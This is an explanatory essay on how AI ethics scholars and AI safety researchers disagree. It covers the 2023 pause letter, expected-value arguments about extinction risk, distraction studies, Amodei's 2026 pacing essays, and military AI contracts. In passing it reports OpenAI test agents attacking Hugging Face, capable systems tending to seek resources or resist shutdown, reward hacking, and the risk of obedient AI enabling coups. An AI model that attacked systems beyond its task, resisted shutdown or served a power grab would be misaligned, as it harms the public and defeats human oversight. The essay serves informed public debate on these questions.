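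Both groups therefore wanted companies to stop racing to build larger models, and a single law on watermarks, audits and liability would have given each of them part of what it asked for. Their different reasons matter more for what happens after a pause. If auditors had found that a new model was safe to control, the institute would have had little reason to keep the pause, but Gebru and her co-authors would still have asked who labelled the data and how much they were paid. A company that documented its data and paid its workers well would have met many of Gebru's group's demands, but it could still have trained the system the institute feared.

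Margaret Mitchell also doubted that the request was workable. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. Her main complaint was about priorities: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The Musk Foundation's role as a major donor to the institute did not reassure her side.

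### Why people signed

Many signatories did not share the institute's main fear. Two MIT students emailed 143 people that spring, nearly all of them early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Their paper, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), reports that almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter.

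Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but signed because he thought it was the first time many technology leaders had publicly called AI too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies cover to be cautious, and worried that a few of them were becoming more powerful than most countries. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that outsourced content moderators were poorly paid and lacked psychological support. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said that civil engineers with a new way of building bridges don't just build one and let the public try it. Gebru used a similar comparison against OpenAI three years later.

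Very few interviewees mentioned the environment, which had come first in the Stochastic Parrots paper. Most of them mentioned jobs.

About three-quarters of the people the students emailed did not contribute, and the students had deliberately written to nearly every early signatory from MIT, so the results don't show what share of all signatories feared extinction. But they refute the assumption, common among critics at the time, that a signature meant agreement with the institute's reasons. Some respondents held views close to those of Gebru and her co-authors and signed anyway, because they cared more about getting public attention than about the wording.

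James Koppel, a software researcher who feared human extinction, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humankind.

### Comparing a certain benefit with an unlikely disaster

Safety researchers often weigh an unlikely disaster by its expected value. They multiply the number of lives at stake by the probability, which gives the average result if the same situation could occur many times. Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A will save 100,000 lives, perhaps by finding errors in medical software. Programme B will cut by one thousandth the chance of an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive. If p is the chance of that event without the programme, then

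expected lives saved by B = p × 0.001 × 8 billion

If p is 1 percent, B lowers it to 0.999 percent and saves 80,000 lives in expectation, so A is the better choice. If p is 10 percent, B saves 800,000 lives in expectation and is eight times as good as A. The programmes tie when p is 1.25 percent, so two donors who agree about the value of a life and how well each programme works will still choose differently if one thinks p is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 2 percent.

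The choice between A and B also depends on when the danger comes. Suppose the total chance is 10 percent, but B pays for safety methods that will be obsolete in ten years. If half the danger falls within those ten years, B saves 400,000 lives. If only a tenth of it does, B saves 80,000 and A is better again. The shorter forecasts that Häggström describes therefore strengthen the case for B, even if the estimate of the total danger stays the same. But if those forecasts are right, researchers may have too little time to achieve the reduction of one thousandth.

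Counting future people changes the answer most. An event that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation from existing. Suppose that 800 billion people would otherwise live later, 100 for each person alive now. This table shows the expected number of lives that B saves or makes possible, depending on how much weight those future people get.

| Chance of the event | Present people only | Future people count one tenth | Future people count fully |
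|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 88,000 | 808,000 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 880,000 | 8.08 million |
| 10% | 800,000 | 8.8 million | 80.8 million |

At full weight, B beats A if the chance is above about 1 in 8,000. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities today, largely because so many people may live then. Some longtermists expect far more than 800 billion future people, and if the number is large enough, B beats A at almost any chance above zero.

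### Objections to the arithmetic

An ethics scholar is likely to ask first where the probability p comes from. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), gives the example of a chatbot with a 1 percent chance of giving wrong medical advice. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital could check both numbers against its records. No such records exist for extinction by AI, and Kasirzadeh warns that numerical methods are of limited use when data on an unprecedented risk are scarce.

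Even people who are very worried disagree widely about the chance of destruction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, another inventor of deep learning, who puts it between 10 and 50 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who puts it at about 80 percent. In the example, B would save 800,000 lives at the lowest of these figures and 6.4 million at the highest, though the one thousandth used to calculate both totals is also a guess.

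Another objection is that the sum treats 80,000 expected lives as 80,000 lives, regardless of whose they are or who put them in danger. A worker whom a company has already injured has a claim against that company, and a larger expected harm to other people doesn't cancel that claim. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint about wealthy people in the global North who call extinction the most important risk. It quotes a description of them as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and points out that misinformation had done damage in Kenya before large language models existed.

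Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the values behind the method. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) is named after an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In it, they trace the hope of a vast population of enhanced people to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this hope drives companies to build AI for every purpose, and that nobody can properly test AI without a defined purpose. In their earlier reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors also called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organization.

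Safety researchers can answer that refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the choice. A foundation that picks A because p is unknown acts as though p were below 1.25 percent. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, on similar grounds. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Preferring B when p is 10 percent doesn't require longtermism, because the table's first column counts only people alive now, including the Kenyan workers, who would also die in an extinction.

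This answers Gebru and Torres well, because their history of the movements does not affect the first column, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of invented numbers. The ranking changes between 1 and 2 percent, and no available method can distinguish those two figures. The calculation justifies spending some of the money on preventing catastrophe, but not most of it. In the last column, one chance in a billion outweighs 100,000 certain deaths if the future is big enough, so the method is probably faulty.

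Koppel's argument works without the multiplication because it is closer to a claim that nobody has the right to risk everyone else's life for gain, even at good odds. An ethics scholar who thinks companies shouldn't test products on the public without consent could accept that principle without estimating p.

### Present harms that build up to a catastrophe

So far A and B have been separate programmes, but Kasirzadeh thinks they may overlap. In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which she calls "decisive", an extremely capable system causes extinction or permanent decline through one abrupt event. Some writers, such as Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, define "catastrophe" as a single decisive event, which excludes any combination of smaller ones.

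Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens the systems a society depends on, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Among these disruptions she includes many harms ethics scholars already study, such as manipulation, false information, discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. For instance, fake recordings might leave voters unwilling to believe an election result, while job losses shrink the tax revenue that pays for repairs. A cyberattack on the electricity grid, which a healthy country would survive, could then bring down a government that voters don't trust and that can't afford to respond.

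Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had made a similar connection in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, arguing that present-day AI could affect existential risks from other, already familiar sources, even without reaching human level. The pause letter cites their paper in the same note as the Stochastic Parrots paper. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper would have been a much better source for a claim that both groups could accept.

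If Kasirzadeh is right, Hinton was too quick to separate his worries from Gebru's. Kasirzadeh recalls that he told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Programme A might save 100,000 lives directly and also make collapse a little less likely, but the second effect has to be large to change how A ranks against B. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, A matches B only if it also achieves seven-eighths of B's reduction in the risk. Work on election fraud or the security of power grids might achieve that, but work on medical errors probably wouldn't.

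The hypothesis is hard to test because Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to determine how much damage is too much. Societies have recovered from world wars and plagues, so a long list of harms does not by itself explain why a collapse would be permanent. An ethics scholar might also dislike having to show that discrimination could end civilization before anyone treats it as urgent. Still, the hypothesis weakens the idea that the two fields must always compete, since each could be working on part of the same danger.

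### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In May 2023 the heads of the main AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics replied that talk of future catastrophe takes attention and money from harms happening now. Britain's House of Lords later said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

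*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds each one less certain than critics suppose. One step is that talk of extinction creates excitement and investment. But ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed may have made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, it would not necessarily take funding from work on present harms. The paper does acknowledge that executives could distract people by using remote dangers to play down present ones.

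The dispute depends in part on whether attention is a fixed quantity. If it is, every article about extinction displaces one about bias. But Häggström points out that alarm about one danger may make people care more about AI in general, including some of the problems the other field studies. In that case, ethics scholars could benefit from the publicity they object to.

Häggström summarizes two early attempts to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI ethics. Erich Grunewald (2023) compared measures of attention and resources for AI ethics before and after the publicity of spring 2023, and found a substantial increase over the rest of the year. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the distraction argument. But GPT-4 came out in the same months and drew attention to AI in general, so AI ethics might have grown faster still if nobody had mentioned extinction.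 Friedrich (2023) avoided that difficulty with an experiment that controlled what people saw. Those who had first learned about safety concerns gave more support to work on the problems of AI ethics.

In the largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasized its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The researchers then measured their worry about each kind of risk. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned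 about the immediate risks than the existential ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make individuals forget about bias or jobs. It is less informative about institutions, because a person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation has to divide its money and a parliamentary committee its sitting days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and concludes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

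Grunewald's totals can't settle that either, because they don't show what AI ethics would have received otherwise. A better test would be to check whether foundations that began to fund safety cut their existing ethics grants, or whether lawmakers dropped planned hearings on hiring software to hold hearings on extinction. There is at least one counterexample. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice jointly called for three U.S. policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

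### The slowdown call of September 2026

The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Hinton told the BBC that the estimate was "not unreasonable". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball finds it odd that a junior employee's resignation caused such alarm when Bostrom and others had said much the same for years.

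A few days later Anthropic's chief executive also called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun that summer to speed up the building of its own successors, which might happen faster than people can learn to understand and control it. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

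Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he did not ask them to stop training models. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help them because some such agreements may be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

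He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. In the worked example, he believes Programme B would have achieved much less than one thousandth in 2023, and that the same money or time would achieve far more now. He says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

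He has a point about the research, but the pause letter's signatories also wanted to use the six months to set up audits, liability rules and regulators. These could have been set up without a dangerous model to study, and would have been useful to have in place before July 2026.

Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that leading executives joined President Trump at the White House on 29 September to sign voluntary safety standards. Trump promised there that America would keep its lead in AI. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

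Some people on the safety side were not satisfied. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Most of the signatories in 2023 came from outside the largest AI companies. In 2026 the people calling for restraint ran those companies, and critics asked what they stood to gain.

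Gebru, who regards talk of superintelligence as marketing, told Democracy Now! that claims of existential risk are overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping regulation to serve themselves. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as people across American politics were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She doesn't claim to know what the executives believe, but she argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way for them to avoid addressing the harm they are already doing.

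Alexander thinks all such explanations are clearly false. He distinguishes three: companies might be advertising their products' power, distracting from present harms, or hoping for rules that only a few large firms could meet.

Alexander's main evidence is that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander adds that people have given up money to warn about AI. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest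 prize with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

Amodei's fears also predate Anthropic. In 2013, before OpenAI existed, he took part in a long discussion about the danger with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race and hoped that AI developers would cooperate.

This evidence is strong against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell software. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings, which successful advertising would not cause. The survey is less useful as a measure of the danger. Its question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody can simply use 10 percent as the probability in an example where everybody dies. Researchers who know how to build a model also have no special record of predicting its effects on civilization. Ball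 similarly complains that interviewers assumed the people making the technology must know best. He would challenge the industry's framing of the question before arguing about the numbers.

Alexander's reply doesn't settle the capture charge, because a sincere person can still prefer the kind of caution that suits his company. Karpf (2026) makes this case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* without accusing Amodei of lying. He agrees that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but it would also keep the current leaders ahead if they all slowed down together.

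The same feature could also make an agreement work. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team skimps on precautions because a rival might overtake it, so a limit that binds everyone removes a reason to skimp. An agreement that makes AI safer may therefore look like one that protects established companies, and nobody can tell the motive from the proposal alone. A more useful test is who sets the limit and who can punish a company that breaks it. Companies that agree on a limit among themselves can relax it when it becomes inconvenient. They can also influence a public regulator, but less easily. The critics of 2026 agree on this point with the pause letter's signatories, who did not want to leave such decisions to technology executives.

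Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, accepts more of the safety case than Gebru does but shares her complaint about where attention goes. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Mills (2026) in the Axios interview *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. But he has "1,000 other things" to worry about that are already going to happen, and he fears that if public panic is all about extinction, nobody will be able to discuss anything else. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he would like people to think more about its benefits, such as better teaching and health care.

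The Zurich experiments give some reason to doubt that the public is as easily distracted as Mollick fears, but they don't test his more serious worry, which is about policy. Some decisions about jobs can't wait until the argument about extinction is over, because companies are already choosing which work to automate. Mollick also shows that people who agree to take the danger seriously can still disagree about how to divide attention. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still think a legislature's next hour would do more good if spent on employment, where lawmakers have a clearer idea of what to do.

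## Military contracts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI: whether technology is neutral

The same AI model can summarize a hospital's records or help choose targets for an air strike. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each agreed to supply models to the US Defense Department, and each has had to decide how responsible it is for what the department does with them.

Ethics scholars generally reject value-neutrality, the view that only a technology's uses can be good or bad, and some suspect safety researchers of holding it. But employees who refuse to sell software to an army usually object to the customer and the purpose, and someone who thought technology was entirely neutral could object for the same reasons. Safety researchers who fear that a weapon will do something nobody ordered already think that the weapon itself matters as well as its use.

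### Project Maven, 2018

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software to pick out objects such as vehicles. When employees learned of the contract in early 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would let the contract expire. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. That autumn it dropped its bid for a $10 billion military cloud contract.

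Google had said that the software only flagged images for people to review. The protesters still objected to helping with military surveillance that might lead to killing. A safety researcher would focus on how often the software mistakes a family car for a military vehicle, and whether the person reviewing the image has time to notice. If Google's software made fewer such mistakes than a rival's, Google's withdrawal could lead to more deaths.

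Google's refusal didn't stop Project Maven. Palantir and other companies took over the work, and in February 2024 the US military used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Nobody knows whether Google's software would have made fewer errors. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google eight years after the refusal, because it might back out again.

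### Project Nimbus, 2024

Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military, under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, Google employees occupied offices in New York and California to demand that the company withdraw from the contract. Police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract. It fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, saying they had disrupted its work.

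Google said Nimbus was for ordinary government ministries, not for highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. The protesters had reason to doubt that Google could ensure this, because in 2021 a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry had said the terms prevented the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. If a supplier can't refuse particular uses, the customer decides how the technology is used, so an ethics scholar who distrusts the customer will want the company to refuse the whole contract.

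Safety research has little to contribute to this dispute, because storage and computing can work as the engineers intended and still help an army do something terrible. A safety researcher could ask about the error rate of any target-selection program that ran on the service, but the protesters would have objected to an accurate program too.

### Anthropic's two limits, 2026

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The following dates come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete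 Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in 2024 and announced its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the contract protected the same two limits, but Turner reports that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Google signed in April. Turner considers its terms even weaker because they state only that certain uses "should not" happen, which binds nobody. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

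Amodei defended his limit on autonomous weapons on safety grounds. He said that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, but accepted that the country might one day need such weapons. He opposed mass surveillance of Americans on ethical grounds, saying it was incompatible with democratic values. As models improve, the safety argument against the weapons weakens, while the ethical argument against surveillance becomes more urgent.

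The phrase "any lawful use" gives little protection against autonomous weapons or surveillance. A Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before a computer could read and summarize everything an agency holds about a person. Turner therefore distinguishes collecting data, which the law restricts in many ways, from profiling people with data the government already has.

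An ethics scholar could also find Anthropic's position too weak. Its surveillance limit protected only Americans, and Anthropic let the military use Claude for most other purposes. Turner says that Amodei still doesn't know what role, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. If Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, it has to trust the military to keep to the contract.

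People also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on such weapons, discusses a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. News reports called it fully autonomous. The drone recognized the gas tanks at a petrol station and crashed into them, but Sparrow doubts that this was full autonomy, because a person had chosen that station and launched the drone towards it. He adds that Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects an air-defence radar and then dives at it, has long had a similar ability. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" might cover both weapons or neither, depending on who interprets it.

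### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic has won one case and lost another, because the department had used two separate laws against it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the measures before her. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department may stop buying Claude. But under Lin's ruling the government may not order all federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

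On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The military can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic has largely lost the Pentagon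 as a customer. Vincent (2026) reported that officials expected in September to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The government's lawyers told the court in San Francisco that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it believed that the department had crossed the company's limits. Anthropic treats these limits as protection against misuse, but they give a commander reason to fear that the system will fail when it is needed.

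### Errors and purposes

A cautious company might tell itself that if it refuses, a careless one will take the contract. Suppose the cautious company's product would do an amount of harm C and the careless company's would do K. If the cautious company refuses, there is a chance q that nobody replaces it. Refusing reduces the expected harm if (1 − q) × K is less than C, or in other words if

q > 1 − C / K

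If the careless company would do twice as much harm, refusal helps only when the chance that no other company steps in is above 50 percent. In 2026 at least six companies accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected, so that chance was close to zero. On these assumptions, Anthropic's refusal alone did little to reduce the harm. Turner responds that companies can raise that chance by acting together. He thinks Google might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier, though he concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway.

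The formula also assumes that a careful supplier does less harm. That is plausible when the harm comes from errors, such as firing at the wrong vehicle. But if the purpose itself is harmful, a more competent supplier may do as much damage or more, and any chance that no other supplier would take the contract is then a reason to refuse it.

Mass surveillance can cause harm whether the model behind it is inaccurate or accurate. Suppose an agency uses a model to search the messages of 340 million people for 10,000 who are planning violence, and the model classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It flags 9,900 of the plotters and about 3.4 million innocent people, so fewer than one in 300 of the people flagged is a plotter. If the model's accuracy rises to 99.99 percent, it flags only about 34,000 innocent people, and more than one in five of the people flagged is a plotter. The second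 model is far more reliable, but anyone who objects to a government reading everybody's messages should worry more about it, because the agency would have less reason to stop using it.

For this reason, the ethics analysis is more convincing about surveillance. The safety analysis is stronger on weapons, because many of the people at risk are not the intended targets. Sparrow and others would object that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong even if it chooses accurately, so reliability is not enough to decide whether such weapons are acceptable either.

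### The neutrality thesis and the bridges of Long Island

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended value-neutrality in 2014 with the American gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. In his view, values belong to people, and nobody can find them by inspecting an object. A designer, an investor and a buyer may each want something different from the same machine, so it is unclear whose values the machine would contain. The argument suits general-purpose AI rather well, since the makers of a language model cannot list its uses in advance.

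Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued in a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, that technology is not neutral. His best-known example is the low bridges over Robert Moses's parkways on Long Island, New York. Winner wrote that Moses had them built too low for buses to keep poor and Black people, who often depended on public transport, away from Jones Beach. If so, the bridges enforced a policy for decades without anyone having to give an order.

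The story may be wrong. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on the memory of one of Moses's aides. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that New York already banned buses from its parkways, and that people could reach the beach by other roads. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper cited a timetable showing that buses ran to Jones Beach. However, in 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges on one of Moses's parkways, which averaged about nine feet high, while those on two parkways north of the city averaged over ten. His measurements make Caro's account more plausible but do not establish Moses's motive, and because buses were already banned, the bridges may have excluded hardly anyone else.

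Winner's argument doesn't depend on this example, and another in the same essay is better suited to AI. In the 1960s, California's farmers adopted a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the state university had developed. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. According to Winner, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. He did not think anyone had plotted this. The machine's price and design favoured the owners of large farms, and the researchers had worked within a system that already favoured them.

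Pitt could answer that the harm still came from decisions about how to use the harvester, since the state could have bought machines for small farms to share. But he would then be conceding that the design made one result easy and another expensive, which is hard to reconcile with a strict neutrality thesis. If a new tool changes what its users can afford to do while the users and their wishes stay the same, the tool has changed the outcome.

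Language models make surveillance cheaper in the same way. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million, largely because people had to read the letters and write the files. A model that can do this work removes one of the main costs of watching everyone. The same model also makes translating medical advice cheaper, so it is not inherently a tool of repression. But the savings are worth most to organizations that already have a lot of data and computing power.

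Winner also made the stronger claim that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. His example was the atomic bomb, which he thought needed a centralized chain of command because it was too dangerous to leave to individual judgement. Many safety researchers similarly think that if a single uncontrolled copy of a very capable AI could be catastrophic, somebody has to guard every copy. Ethics scholars have reason to distrust this conclusion, because the guards would probably be the companies and governments whose power already worries them.

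### What machine learning papers value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues looked for values in research, an earlier stage than finished objects like the bridges and the harvester. They chose 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences, noting how each paper justified its project, which qualities it praised, whether it mentioned possible harms, and who had employed or funded its authors. A second person annotated 40 percent of the papers as a check.

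Only 15 percent of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. The researchers identified 59 values. The most frequent were performance, generalization (working on new data), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work, and novelty. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Over the decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 percent, and the share with an author from one of the largest technology companies rose from 13 to 47 percent.

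These numbers are good evidence that influential researchers rarely explained whom their work would serve. They are weaker evidence of what the researchers cared about, since a short technical paper has little room for politics and reviewers at the time didn't ask for it. NeurIPS began requiring statements on broader impact in 2020, after the study's period, so a newer sample would contain more mentions of harm even if researchers were no more concerned about it. Highly cited papers are a reasonable sample for studying influence, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the field.

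Birhane and her co-authors also conclude that researchers define the leading values in ways that tend to centralize power. For instance, when efficiency means handling ever larger datasets, it mainly benefits organizations that have such datasets. This conclusion relies more on interpretation than on counting, because a paper could also use the word "efficiency" for a method that needs less computing power, which can help a small hospital too.

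Safety researchers can accept most of these findings. They also complain that the field rewards performance on a measure and ignores what the measure leaves out, because reward hacking begins with those omissions. They would worry about the 1 percent too, but mainly because the missing discussion might have covered loss of control.

### Whether alignment can ignore the owner

Safety researchers only partly treat technology as neutral. The orthogonality thesis, that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, resembles neutrality. But safety researchers also expect capable systems to acquire tendencies that nobody chose, such as seeking resources or resisting shutdown. No user decided that OpenAI's test agents should break into Hugging Face. If only the uses of a technology could be good or bad, it would be hard to say what was wrong with those agents, because the attack was not part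 of OpenAI's intended use.

Many of the same researchers do treat alignment as an engineering problem separate from the question of who owns the system. In an influential 2018 definition, Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it is trying to do what H wants. The definition applies whether H is a nurse or the head of a secret police force. Christiano meant to isolate one difficult problem, and he did not claim that solving it would make the world good. But critics regard the separation itself as a form of neutrality, because researchers who make it present obedience as a technical achievement and leave others to decide whom the AI obeys.

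A safety researcher can reply that if a military AI pursued goals of its own and nobody could control it, it would matter little whether a general, a company or an elected parliament had bought it. People who want AI to serve the public therefore need a solution to the control problem as much as the Pentagon does.

This is a sound argument about a complete loss of control, but it doesn't show that researchers can leave the question of ownership until later. Present systems are useful to their owners even though they obey imperfectly. The Pentagon wanted Claude without limits because it worked, and each improvement in obedience makes a model more valuable to every government that can obtain it. A perfectly aligned weapon would fire on a crowd even when soldiers might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who come from the safety side, warn that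 a small group could use obedient AI to seize power because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Under Christiano's definition, such systems would be aligned with the plotters.

The separation is also hard to maintain in engineering. The philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind argued in 2020 that the technical and moral parts of alignment affect each other, because the methods engineers choose limit which values they can give a system. A contract can also determine whether a safety filter stays on, however well engineers built it. Fortune quotes a post in which Turner says Google accepted in its contract that it could not veto uses and agreed to change its safety filters for the government.

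### Alex Turner's departure

Turner worked on alignment as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His campaign began in January 2026, after federal immigration officers killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. In February he turned to the Pentagon's demands. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he quotes DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the terms of its 2014 sale to Google ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. But in February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

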